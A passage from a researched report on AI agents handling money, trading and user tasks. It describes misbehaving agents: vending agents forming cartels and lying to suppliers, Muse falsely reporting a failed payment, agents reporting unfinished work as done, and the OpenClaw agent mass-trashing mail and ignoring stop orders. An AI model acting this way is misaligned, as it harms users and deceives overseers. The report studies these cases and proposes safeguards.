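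Anthropic also appointed a second agent as manager, which helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager tripled refunds and doubled store credits, and it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee told them about a 1958 US law that bans such contracts.

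The improved results don't come from an unsupervised buyer. Anthropic never gave Claudius a way to pay, so a person checked every purchase.

Andon Labs also runs a simulated version, Vending-Bench, with no people involved. In the second edition, an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. The score is an average over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that the agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day and bargains with suppliers by email. The second edition added dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds.

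The latest results suggest that models have become much better at making money and that they now make different mistakes. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, in a competition between three models in summer 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and then undercut it. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 such agreements and lied to suppliers. Distill Intelligence reports that Claude Fable 5 earned less than expected but formed price-fixing cartels in most of its runs. When Claudius gave money away in 2025, its owner could see the loss, but an owner who checked only the bank balance would not notice price-fixing, which is illegal in most countries.

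When running a larger business, an agent may also forget to look at the accounts. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2026) had eleven models run the finances of a simulated lending company for 132 months. Each month the agent could close the books, try to raise money or do nothing. Fewer than a fifth of the runs reached the end without running out of cash. Two finance professionals both succeeded in the same simulation, closing the books in 94% of months. GPT-5.4 did nothing in 99% of months and failed every time, while a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, survived four runs out of five. The simulator produced perfect accounts whenever an agent closed the books, so the failures were due more to poor attention and planning than to poor bookkeeping.

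### The payment that had "failed"

Most tests of agents moving money use simulated companies and banks. The best models of late 2026 complete about 65% of AutomationBench's finance tasks. In τ³-Banking, agents handle disputes and accounts for a bank's customers under about 700 policy documents. Mercor reports that the top score is 59.8%, from Kimi K3.1 Pro. The evidence on consumer agents with a real card is mainly individual cases.

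In The Information's *Meta’s Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414*, a journalist had Muse book two nights at a Marriott hotel in Santa Monica, California, in September 2026. Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), a machine-written French summary of the article, gives the details. Muse reported that the transaction had failed and the card had not been charged, although the payment had gone through. After the journalist sent a screenshot of the charge, Muse came up with a confirmation number. But it had made two separate bookings for the same stay. The hotel's staff cancelled one, which saved the journalist another $408 plus taxes and fees.

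The false report may have come from the model misreading a web page or from the payment software giving it a wrong error message. If Muse tried again after the error, that would explain the second booking.

To make a payment, a program sends a request over the internet and waits for a reply. If none comes within, say, 30 seconds, the request may have been lost before it reached the bank, or the bank may have made the payment and its reply was lost. The program gets the same error in both cases. If it tries again, it may pay twice, and if it treats the payment as made, the bill may stay unpaid.

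Even rare errors of this kind add up. If 1% of payments end with an unclear error, and half of those have gone through, an agent that always tries again will pay twice on 0.5% of payments. For a user who makes 20 payments a month, that is an average of one double payment every ten months.

Language models add errors of their own, because they often judge the outcome from a web page designed for people. If they report that a successful payment failed, it can be made a second time. They also report failed tasks as done, as the AutomationBench agents did, and this can lead to a late fee or a missed booking.

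### How ordinary software prevents double payments

An agent that gets an unclear error should first check what happened. If it was booking a hotel room, it should check both the card's recent charges and the hotel's list of bookings, because the bank and the hotel keep separate records and one can change without the other. A new charge may take a few minutes to appear. If the agent still can't tell what happened, it should report the outcome as unknown and stop.

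A second safeguard works even if the agent doesn't check. Many payment services, including Stripe, let a program attach a unique code, called an idempotency key, to a payment request. If the same code arrives again, the service returns the result of the first request instead of charging the card again.

However, every attempt at the same purchase has to use the same code. If an agent hits an error and fills in the hotel's form again from the beginning, it will usually create a new order with a new code, and the hotel will treat it as a second booking. The harness can prevent this by storing one code per purchase when it controls the payment request, but it often can't when the agent is clicking through a website.

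One of the two harnesses that Benchek and colleagues tested blocks any tool call identical to an earlier one. This would not stop a second booking with a different room type, and it would block a sensible retry after a payment that really had failed. For purchases, a looser rule is better, one that makes the agent ask the user before paying a similar amount to the same payee within a few days.

These safeguards needn't slow an agent down much, because few of its steps change anything outside its own records. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a 22-minute run of 98 actions in which only two did. One renamed an account and the other sent a message to the wrong person.

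### Which mistakes an outside record can catch

A bank statement is a useful check because the bank writes it and the agent can't change it. Other money tasks have similar records, but each leaves some mistakes undetected:

| Task | Outside record | What the record won't catch |
|---|---|---|
| Entering payments | Bank statement | A wrong category |
| Tracking a debt | Lender's statement | A false entry that makes the balances agree |
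| Paying a bill | Biller's account and bank statement | A bill that was wrong in the first place |
| Booking or ordering | Seller's confirmation and card charge | A second order, if the agent looks only for the first |
| Choosing categories | None until an accountant or tax office looks | Most mistakes, for months |
| Choosing what to buy and at what price | None | A poor choice or an inflated price |
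| Running a shop | Cash balance | Which decision lost money, or whether a profit was legal |

The first four rows suit software that compares records automatically. It should fetch the bank's or seller's record directly instead of relying on what the agent reports. It should also send a person any entry whose only purpose is to make two balances match. In the loan example, the owner would then have seen the $1,050 they had supposedly contributed and known at once that the contribution never happened.

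There is no comparable check on the agent's categories and choices unless the user creates one. An accountant can review a sample of entries each month, and before the agent starts shopping, the user can write down the most they expect to pay. Such a figure would have exposed the problem with Claudius's metal cubes before the sale, because their cost was available but nobody had made the agent look it up.

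## Can agents be left to manage investments?

An agent that manages investments may carry out a plan or make the decisions itself. Suppose a user has $10,000 and wants to keep 60% in a share fund and 40% in a bond fund. Shares rise by 20% while bonds stay level, so the share fund is worth $7,200 out of $11,200, or 64%. To rebalance, or return to the planned split, the agent has to move $480 from the share fund to the bond fund. Any other amount is wrong, and a program can check the order before it reaches the broker. Buying $200 of a fund on the first of each month is the same kind of job.

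In discretionary trading, the agent chooses what to buy and sell, when, and how much. Nobody can tell on the day whether a choice was right, because a profit or loss doesn't by itself show whether the decision was sensible. Researchers have tested discretionary trading almost exclusively, so there is much less evidence about the easier job that most savers need.

### Alpha Arena

The best-known trial, Alpha Arena, run by the American company Nof1, began in October 2025. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the rules. Six models each had $10,000 of real money to trade without human intervention. They traded perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies, which are contracts that follow a coin's price and let a trader use leverage, betting on a rise or a fall with much more money than the trader has put up. Every two or three minutes, the harness sent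 each model recent prices, trading volumes and the state of its account, but no news.

On 19 October, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about $10,260 in its account and used leverage to buy 0.62 bitcoin at about $108,000 per bitcoin, a position worth $67,000. Every 1% move in bitcoin's price then changed the account's value by about 6.5%. The price rose by 2.8% in under 16 hours, the position closed automatically at its target price, and Claude made about $1,800 before fees.

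*把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal Sina (新浪网), gives results after 17 days of Alpha Arena, an experiment that put AI models in real financial markets. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gained 22% and DeepSeek v3.1 gained 5%. Claude lost 31%, Grok 4 lost 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 57% and GPT-5 lost 63%. The six accounts together lost 28%.

Qwen made 43 trades in that time and Gemini made 238. Frequent trading is expensive even when the fee is small. If an exchange charges 0.05% on each purchase and sale, an agent that trades with five times its own money pays 0.5% of its account to open and close one position, and 20 such trades cost about 10%. Fees affected results most in Nof1's practice runs, because the agents kept taking tiny profits that the fees wiped out. The company rewrote the agents' instructions, asking for fewer, larger trades, each with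 a planned exit.

The models were also sensitive to wording that a person would hardly notice. Early instructions clearly stated that prices were listed from newest to oldest, but several models still read them in the opposite order and mistook a rising market for a falling one, or the reverse. Using both "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same sum made some models hesitate. Nof1 also told the models to bet more when they were more confident, although it found that their stated confidence seemed unrelated to how well they traded.

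From 20 November to early December, Alpha Arena moved to tokens that track the prices of American technology stocks. Eight models each received $10,000 for each of four contests. One contest had no special conditions, one required strict limits on losses, one let the models see their rivals' results, and one encouraged high leverage. According to a 2026 Bloomberg report in ThinkAdvisor, only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the whole portfolio lost about a third of its money. The best model, Grok 4.20, made 158 trades in the contest where it could see its rivals' results, while Qwen made 1,418 with the same prompt. A Qwen model had made only 43 trades in the whole cryptocurrency season.

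Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, concludes that nobody can yet give a model money and leave it to trade. He adds that models need a sophisticated harness to have any chance. This may be true, but his company plans to sell such a harness. A planned second season will give models web search, more data and more time to think. It had not begun as of 27 November 2026, according to 新浪网.

### Other live trials

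Alpha Arena did not compare the models with an ordinary investment, so its results could reflect two bad fortnights in the market as much as bad trading. Other researchers have run longer trials or added such a comparison, but few have done both.

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) had 21 models trade imaginary money at live prices for 50 trading days from August to October 2025. Each model managed one portfolio of 15 large American stocks and cash, and another of contracts on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events such as a recession. All 21 made money on stocks, with returns of 1.8% to 6.3%, but 17 lost money on Polymarket, the worst losing 58%. The trial left out trading costs. The stock gains may only reflect a rising market, and the results table has no index fund to compare them with.

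*When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared trading agents with buying and holding the same asset. In its Agent Market Arena, agents traded Tesla, the drug company BioMarin, bitcoin and ether for about two months in 2025. Each agent decided once a day whether to buy, sell or hold, using imaginary money and paying no trading costs. Buying and holding Tesla shares would have gained 46.9%. The InvestorAgent design gained 40.8% on Tesla with GPT-4.1, 33.0% with GPT-4o and 10.6% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. On BioMarin, whose shares fell by 6.9%, the GPT-4.1 version gained 3.8%.

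In April 2026, the University of Hong Kong (HKU) gave ten models $100,000 each to trade currencies, precious metals and a US stock index. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) reports that after six weeks Alibaba's Qwen was up 9.9% and DeepSeek was down 15.1%. DeepSeek, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made more than 1,000 trades, and the more active models did no better than the rest.

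The largest record comes from DX Research Group, a company that runs trading platforms for agents. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two fleets of agents. Users could write a strategy and set controls for risk and trading frequency, but the agents chose the trades. In the spring, 3,505 agents traded real money in 12 memecoins (joke cryptocurrencies) for 21 days and paid 2.3% on every trade. Only 16% of the accounts finished in profit, and the median account lost about half its value.

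Over the summer, a second fleet of agents traded perpetual futures, mostly in simulated accounts. In the four days to 15 August 2026, they made a profit on 41% of 353 completed trades. People trading on the same exchange, with accounts of $1,000 to $100,000, made a profit on 50% of 16,009 trades. Both groups held their positions for about two hours, so the comparison is at least between similar kinds of trading.

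That comparison is weaker than it looks. Trades opened on the same day rise and fall with the same market, so the 353 trades are not independent. Barton and colleagues found that treating trades as independent made their margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow. Correcting for this raises the standard error on the 41% from 2.6 points to about 6.5, so the nine-point gap could plausibly be chance. They also took the human traders from the exchange's leaderboard, which may favour successful ones. The summer fleet's total loss is better evidence against it. It lost $217,000, most of it simulated, between 8 June and 26 July, and would have lost $148,000 even without fees.

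All these trials tested discretionary trading:

| Trial | Market | Length | Real money? | Trading costs | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, 2025 | Cryptocurrency futures | 17 days | Yes | Real | Other models |
| Alpha Arena, 2025 | Tokens tracking US technology stocks | About two weeks | Yes | Real | Other models |
| LiveTradeBench, 2025 | US stocks and Polymarket | 50 trading days | No | None | Other models |
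| Agent Market Arena, 2025 | Two stocks, two cryptocurrencies | About two months | No | None | Buying and holding |
| HKU, 2026 | Currencies, metals, a share index | Six weeks | Not stated | Not stated | Other models |
| DX spring fleet, 2026 | 12 memecoins | 21 days | Yes | 2.3% a trade | No outside group |
| DX summer fleet, 2026 | Cryptocurrency and other futures | Ten weeks, of which the win rates cover four days | Mostly no | Fees only | Human traders |

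### Why not test on past prices?

With a backtest, which replays past prices, a researcher could test an agent on twenty years of trading in an afternoon, but the language model has read about those years. If it trades March 2020, it may already know that share prices crashed and then recovered. Testing a method with information that nobody had at the time is called lookahead bias.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured how much GPT-5.6 Luna remembered by asking it, without providing any data, how particular stocks had moved over 20-day stretches of 2022. It named the right direction 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For dates after its training ended, its guesses were much less closely related to the actual movements.

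The replay can also reveal future information. Companies often publish results after the stock exchange closes at 4 pm. If a researcher matches news to prices by date alone, the simulated trader can read a 4:05 pm headline and buy at the 4 pm price, which the news has not yet affected. Wang tested a simple rule that bought after good company results and bet on a fall after bad ones. The rule earned 0.32% a trade when he matched headlines to prices by date, but lost 0.07% when he showed it each headline only after publication and let it trade at the next opening price.

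A live test avoids both problems because it uses market days that haven't happened yet. But those days can't be repeated, so a model released next month can't trade on the same days as models tested earlier, and nobody can rerun the test to see whether the winner was lucky.

Wang therefore tried to reduce lookahead bias in the backtest. He showed the models each headline only after the minute it was published and ran six models 91 times over three periods: the rising market of January to November 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. In 48 of the runs he also hid company names and dates. These changes can't remove everything the models remember, but lookahead bias generally improves an agent's results, so a failure in this backtest is more convincing than a success. None of the agents showed a reliable ability to beat the market.

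### What a short record can prove

Suppose an agent has no skill at all and its account has a daily volatility of 2%, meaning that 2% is the standard deviation of its daily returns. Ups and downs partly cancel, so the spread of results grows with the square root of the number of days. Over ten trading days, the standard deviation is

2% × √10 = 6.3%

About one in six unskilled agents will finish more than 6.3% up, and about one in six more than 6.3% down. If eight unskilled agents compete and their results are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one will finish more than 6.3% up, which could be mistaken for skill.

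Leverage makes the spread of returns far wider. If a cryptocurrency typically moves by 2% a day and an agent holds a position five times the size of its account, the standard deviation of its return over 17 days is about 41%. On those assumptions, Qwen's 22% gain in Alpha Arena and Claude's 31% loss are both less than one standard deviation from zero, and GPT-5's 63% loss is only about one and a half. Luck could therefore explain most of the losses as well as Qwen's profit.

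How long would a fair test take? The usual measure of an investment strategy is its Sharpe ratio, which is its average yearly return above that of safe cash, divided by its yearly volatility. A strategy that beats cash by 8% a year with a volatility of 16% has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. To see whether a record could be luck, statisticians divide the average return by its margin of error to get a t-statistic, and conventionally want at least 2. For a strategy with steady odds,

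expected t-statistic = Sharpe ratio × √(number of years)

The average t-statistic equals the annual Sharpe ratio multiplied by the square root of the number of years. For a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, it is 0.1 after ten trading days and reaches 2 after 16 years. Because 2 is the average outcome at that point, the strategy has only about an even chance of passing. Reaching the same average takes four years with a ratio of 1 and one year with a ratio of 2. A strategy that loses money at the same rate takes just as long to identify from its returns.

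GPT-4.1, the best stock trader in LiveTradeBench, had a Sharpe ratio of 2.64. That would be excellent if sustained over a career, but over 50 trading days it gives a t-statistic of about 1.2, which is too low to rule out luck. InvestorAgent had a ratio of 6.47 trading Tesla over two months, with a t-statistic of about 2.6. Holding Tesla over the same period had a ratio of 6.00, a t-statistic of about 2.4 and a higher return, so InvestorAgent's result shows little beyond the rise in Tesla's shares.

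A fair test of skill therefore has to measure alpha, the part of a portfolio's return that its exposure to the market and to common investing styles doesn't explain. In Wang's backtests, alpha estimated from a single run of about a year had a standard error of about 7 percentage points a year, so an agent would have had to beat the market by roughly 14 points for its result to be distinguishable from luck. Rerunning the same model with a different random seed changed its return by an average of 5.2 points.

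Pooling many runs gives a more precise estimate. The mean alpha of Wang's 91 runs was −2.3% a year, and the true figure plausibly lies between −4.7% and 0.1%. Any edge these models have with this setup is therefore probably small, though the runs cover only three periods of market history. Jim Moran, who writes the investment blog Flat Circle, compared 11 public trading contests and found that the median model made money in only two, according to ThinkAdvisor. Many such contests cover similar markets and months, so they amount to fewer than 11 separate tests.

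Short trials are better evidence of an agent's trading habits than of its profitability, because two weeks contain few market moves but thousands of decisions. An agent that makes 1,418 trades in that time pays trading costs on each one, whichever way the market goes.

### Would a better model or setup fix it?

Models have improved greatly at mathematics and programming in the past year, but there is little sign so far that more capable models trade better. In LiveTradeBench, a model's ranking for general ability had almost no correlation with its return on stocks (0.05) and a negative correlation with its return on Polymarket (−0.38). The Hong Kong researchers also found that the models that reasoned best were not the best traders.

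Barton and colleagues replayed 416 market situations from their platform to Claude Fable 5, one of the strongest models of June 2026, and two Qwen models. They couldn't tell which model made better decisions. Fable was much more consistent, changing its choice in 35% of cases when it faced the same situation again, compared with 90–95% for the Qwen models. Fable cost $204 to run, while one of the Qwen models cost $8.

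When luck affects results this much, failing to find a difference is weak evidence. A model with a real but modest edge could have taken part in any of these trials without being noticed. Wang's six models were small or middling, and none of the trials included the leading models of late 2026. The evidence rules out the claim that trading skill has already arrived along with general ability, but not the possibility that it will.

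Better agent design might also improve results. Qian and colleagues concluded that an agent's design affected its results more than its model did. But in their Tesla tests, InvestorAgent earned between 10.6% and 40.8% depending only on the model it used, so two months of trading isn't enough to establish which matters more.

The DX fleets provide better evidence on setup because they made so many trades. In the summer fleet, the median agent borrowed to trade at five times its stake whether markets were calm or volatile. As a result, the exchange force-closed (liquidated) 0.7% of positions in the calmest coins and 4.3% in the most volatile. Liquidations affected only 205 of 6,400 positions but caused 74% of the gross losses. When told to work out how far the price could fall before liquidation, agents did so in 45% of cases but still bet the same amount.

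Barton and colleagues calculated that if ordinary software had closed every position at a 2% loss or a 4% gain, the average result would have improved by 0.39% per position, mostly by preventing liquidations. However, none of the 16 exit rules they tried would have made the fleet profitable. Wang found that instructions about risk also improved returns, mainly by changing how much stock the agents held and when. The choice of stocks contributed little to the improvement. A good setup can prevent avoidable losses, which is valuable, but it does not give the agent an advantage in the market.

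*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result, but for fixed fallback rules rather than a language model. A simulated account running on those rules gained 34.5% from March to August 2026, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 index of large American companies gained 14.4%. The account also had a deeper fall than the fund during that period. The researchers tested the versions that used language models only by replaying the period afterwards. If the difference between the account's returns and the index's had a volatility of 25% a year, a lead of 20 points over five and a half months would be about 1.2 standard deviations, so the gain is encouraging for the rules, but the record is too short to prove much even about them.

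Moran argues that the public contests handicap the agents, which lack a hedge fund's private research and fast trading. Alexander Izydorczyk, formerly head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, points out that anyone whose agent does start beating the market will keep quiet about it. Both points are fair, but they offer little reassurance to someone using a consumer app, who has neither a hedge fund's data nor access to a successful agent that its owner keeps secret.

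### Why good analysis need not pay

An index fund holds a broad slice of the market rather than selected investments. To beat one, an agent needs to know something that prices don't already reflect.

Suppose a company's shares will be worth $110 if its profits beat forecasts and $90 if they don't. An agent studies the accounts and correctly estimates a 68% chance that profits will beat forecasts. The shares are then worth 0.68 × $110 + 0.32 × $90, or $103.60, on average. If other traders have done the same analysis, the price is already $103.60, and the agent gains nothing on average by buying, even though its analysis was correct.

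ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025, ThinkAdvisor reports, in tests run by Intelligent Alpha, a firm with a fund that relies on language models. The figure is plausible and reflects real analytical skill, but whether that skill makes money depends on how far market prices already reflect such predictions.

Wang's agents recognized good news but made no measurable profit from it. The five models that traded regularly all preferred stocks with good news, and they bought after good earnings or guidance, the most important kind, 1.5 to 2.8 times as often as after other good news. But they couldn't trade until the next morning, when the price had already moved and any remaining gain was too small to measure. Two of the models earned about as much with no headlines, or with headlines about the wrong companies, as they did with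 the right ones.

The agents did worse at timing the market. In the replay of 2020, they had 69% of their money in stocks at the peak in February, 14% at the bottom in March and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery. They had sold low and bought back high. In the rising market of 2026, the best model's average return was 8.1%, compared with 12.1% for the index fund.

Before costs, investors as a group can only earn what the market earns, so one trader can beat the index only if another falls short of it. If agents all become better analysts at the same time, prices will reflect their analysis sooner, which could make markets more accurate without making any user richer.

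### When many agents trade alike

Agents that reach the same conclusion will place the same orders. On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents in DX's spring fleet bought a memecoin called FEET within an hour. They all ran on the same Qwen model and followed the same 12 coins. Over the three weeks, their portfolios became more alike.

Barton and colleagues also count 3,878 sell cascades, meaning at least ten agents selling within ten minutes. But the fleet made about 300,000 transactions in 21 days, or roughly 100 every ten minutes, so ten sales in that time were not rare. The rush into FEET is much stronger evidence of herding.

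The harness alone can cause agents to herd into the same investments. Agents in the summer fleet saw a list of the three fastest-rising coins. They bought the third-ranked coin 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not listed, although the two were in much the same position in the market. Listing a fourth coin would therefore have changed what the fleet bought.

Using models from different companies reduces the risk that agents all trade in the same direction, but doesn't remove it, because the models can react alike to the same news. During a rally in technology stocks in August 2025, the 21 models in LiveTradeBench cut their average cash holdings from 17% to 7.5% within four trading days. When prices fell sharply on 10 October, most raised their cash again. Three days later, after headlines that barely moved the market, most switched from betting against a ceasefire in Ukraine to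 betting on one.

If agents managed enough money, their selling would push prices down and prompt other agents to sell. Each user would get a worse price than the model saw when it decided. A rule such as "sell if the shares fall 8%" protects one account but could deepen a crash if a million accounts followed it. Simulated trials can't reveal this danger because simulated orders don't move real prices. Yu and colleagues explicitly assume that an agent's trades have no effect on the market.

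The danger depends on the size of the market. A few thousand agents can dominate trading in a memecoin, but they would make up a negligible share of trading in Apple or Microsoft, and none of these trials shows agents moving a major stock market. Prevention is a matter for exchanges and regulators because no single user can do it.

### Leaving an agent with a fixed plan

These results aren't evidence against an agent that buys the same index fund every month, because the trials didn't test one. The nearest evidence is how well trading agents obeyed their rules.

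Agents usually changed their investments in the direction they were told to. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% in cash in uncertain markets, it held less stock in all six comparisons, by an average of 30 points. In the DX summer fleet, agents whose users named a level of leverage followed it closely. But Luna may have taken the cash instruction as general advice to be careful rather than an exact rule. Wang's agents already kept about half their money in cash on average, so a 30% minimum may not have required such a large change.

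Some lapses would be serious in a savings plan. One DX agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted, and was still citing that strategy three weeks later. Other agents traded much more often than their users' frequency settings allowed, because the written strategies seemed to call for it. In one 48-hour period, a software fault left 24 of 35 new positions without the automatic exit orders meant to protect them. In an early version of Alpha Arena, a model that was not allowed to choose "hold" more than three times in a row issued a meaningless change of plan and then went back to holding.

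A fixed plan doesn't need this kind of judgement. Many brokers already offer automatic monthly purchases, and rebalancing takes a few lines of arithmetic. The agent can explain the plan, help the user set it up and notice when a payment fails, while ordinary software calculates and places the orders. If the agent places them instead, the software should reject any order that differs from the plan in fund, amount or date. This check would allow the $480 sale at the start but block a sudden order to sell everything in a crash.

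Discretionary trading has no plan to check an agent's orders against. A separate account, such as the one Robinhood requires, limits how much the agent can lose but doesn't make its trades more likely to profit. Someone who wants to try it should put in only what they can afford to lose, and compare the results with an index fund's over years rather than weeks.

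## Do instructions, approvals and stop commands hold an agent back?

Software that checks an agent's orders against a plan still works when the model has lost track of the plan. Many users rely on a weaker safeguard, an instruction in the conversation to wait for approval. In February 2026, an agent lost such an instruction, began clearing out its user's inbox, and continued despite her messages telling it to stop.

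### The OpenClaw inbox case

Summer Yue directs work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, at Meta's superintelligence lab. She ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini and gave it orders through WhatsApp. It worked well for weeks on her "toy" inbox, a small one with no important mail. She then asked it to check her real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes her screenshot of what followed.

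The real inbox was so large that it triggered context compaction, and according to Yue, her instruction disappeared when the harness summarised the conversation. The agent began running commands on the mailbox, including one labelled "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", which made an exception for messages on a list to keep.

At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on, with a note to keep looping until it had cleared everything old. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and shut down the processes there.

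Meta's safety director later asked the OpenClaw agent whether it remembered her instruction. According to Landymore, in *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," and said it had trashed and archived "hundreds of emails". Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it also saved a rule to its memory to show the plan and get approval before acting.

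The screenshot is good evidence for the commands and the ignored messages, but the amount of damage is uncertain. "Hundreds" is the agent's own figure. TechBriefly (2026) reported more than 200, and Gizmodo wrote that the agent had deleted her entire inbox, which goes beyond Yue's quoted posts. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails. Yue may have been able to recover all the emails, because archiving and trashing are usually reversible.

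The cause is uncertain too. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* presents compaction as Yue's own explanation. She had tried beforehand to delete every instruction to "be proactive" from the agent's settings files, but said she might have missed one. Tom's Hardware adds that the agent was already archiving old mail from other accounts, so it may have carried that job over to the new inbox.

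The agent's confession doesn't settle the question. OpenClaw keeps the full conversation on disk after compaction, so the agent may have had access to the instruction again by the time Yue asked. A model may also simply agree with an upset user.

### How a summary loses an instruction

Yue's explanation is plausible because researchers have since reproduced the failure. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b a mock inbox and told it to suggest deletions but not act until the user said so. Compaction began once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens (word fragments). The researchers then sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion.

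The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of them. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the instruction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%). These percentages are rough because the sessions combined only 20 random starts with five ways of saying "continue".

The harness prompts for a summary that will let the work continue, so the summary covers the goal, the progress so far and the next steps. An instruction such as "wait for my approval" fits none of these categories and can be left out. In one session, the user had asked for suggestions, but the summary described the task as deleting promotional mail and spam. A model that reads only that summary cannot tell that anything is missing.

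The weeks of success with the toy inbox were therefore weak evidence. A small inbox may never trigger compaction, and compaction loses less from shorter conversations. In one of Wang and colleagues' larger tests, about 90% of instructions survived when the conversation was 10,000 tokens long, but far fewer did at 100,000. Across their main tests, the summaries kept only 17% of such instructions. With one summariser, calling an instruction important raised the share that survived from 24% to 38%.

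Models can also overlook instructions that are still present in a long conversation, so Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, separated the effect of length from the effect of losing the rule in a summary. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1 never broke the rule when it was visible in a long, uncompressed conversation. It broke the rule 60% of the time when a summary omitted it, and never when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports the same pattern. Agents crossed their limits in 87% of runs when compaction left the limits out, and in none when compaction kept them.

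In Chen's main test, seven models never broke a rule when they had the full conversation, but they did so in 30% of runs after compaction replaced it with a summary. The figure was 50% for rules specific to one organisation, such as not emailing outsiders or not spending more than $100, and 6% for things that models tend to refuse anyway, such as revealing a customer's social security number. A user's request to be asked before the agent acts resembles the organisation's rules, because the model has no other reason to follow it. Chen deliberately kept the summaries very short, which caused more rules to be lost. As the limit tightened from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%.

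It also mattered where the rule was. In a smaller test with three models, compaction raised the rate of violations by these amounts:

| Where the agent received the rule | Increase in violations after compaction |
|---|---|
| System message, a fixed text that the harness always keeps | 0 points |
| The user's instruction in the conversation | 50 points |
| An entry loaded from the agent's memory | 45 points |
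| The output of a tool, such as a policy document | 33 points |

The rule that Yue's agent saved to its memory would therefore help only if the harness supplied it again after every compaction.

Harnesses can preserve instructions through compaction with little overhead. Chen copied the rules back in after each compaction, using about 47 tokens, and violations fell to zero. Wang and colleagues had a small model read the user's messages and keep a separate list of instructions. The list retained over 90% of them, and in multiple-choice tests the main model then chose the permitted option 93–96% of the time. OpenClaw's *Compaction* guide says the system now preserves a copy of the user's current request, but it describes one fallback as "deliberately lossy", and older requests can still disappear.

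Compaction can also change an agent's behaviour when no prohibition is involved. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes a coding agent that had decided how to do a job exactly as its user had asked. Compaction removed that decision, and the agent then behaved differently. Nobody had set up the session to make this happen.

An agent that remembers an instruction may still not follow it. In the mock inbox, the researchers repeated the instruction in their first message after compaction, yet the agent deleted mail in 13 of 100 sessions. It gave more weight to finishing the job than to following the instruction.

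An approval step enforced by software still works when the model loses an instruction or doesn't follow it, but it has to cover every way the agent can reach the mailbox. Yue's agent ran typed commands on her computer, so requiring approval only for a separate "delete email" tool would not have stopped it. The programmers in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey, use agents designed to look for another way when a user denies a request.

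### Why the stop messages didn't work

When a message arrived, OpenClaw first checked whether the entire message was one of a few stop commands. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a record of a change to the program's code, shows that before the change these were "/stop" and six single words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. If Yue had that earlier version, OpenClaw treated her three orders as ordinary conversation because none of them matched, but the single word "stop" would probably have worked.

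By default, the harness collected ordinary messages that arrived during a job and gave them to the model when the job ended, according to an older guide copied in OpenClaw Lab's *Command Queue*. With that setting, the model would have read "STOP OPENCLAW" only after it finished clearing the inbox. Yue's setting is unknown, but the default would explain why the agent neither obeyed her nor argued.

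Within days, the developers added "stop openclaw", "do not do that" and stop commands in other languages to a test release numbered for 24 February (OpenClaw, 2026). A stop command still has to be the whole message, so "stop deleting my email" would presumably be treated as ordinary conversation. By default, the program now passes ordinary messages to the model during a job, after any running tools have finished and before the model's next decision (OpenClaw, *Command queue*). The model gets them sooner this way, but it still has to interpret them correctly and comply.

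A real stop command goes to the harness, which ends the loop regardless of what the model would have done next. Shutting down the program, as Yue did, works even if the harness has stopped responding. A user who is away from the computer can revoke the agent's access in the mail account's security settings. The agent may keep running, but the mail service will reject its later commands.

None of these methods reverses what the agent has already done, and a mail server may finish a bulk command that it has already accepted. An agent that trashed two messages a second would remove 360 in the three minutes between Yue's first question and her last order. Yue was watching, but nobody is awake to stop an agent that works overnight. A software limit, such as 50 deletions an hour, is more useful in that case than a stop button.

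### Do people read what they approve?

An approval step works only if the person answering it pays attention. Most of the evidence comes from programmers, who began using agents earlier than most people and answer many approval prompts.

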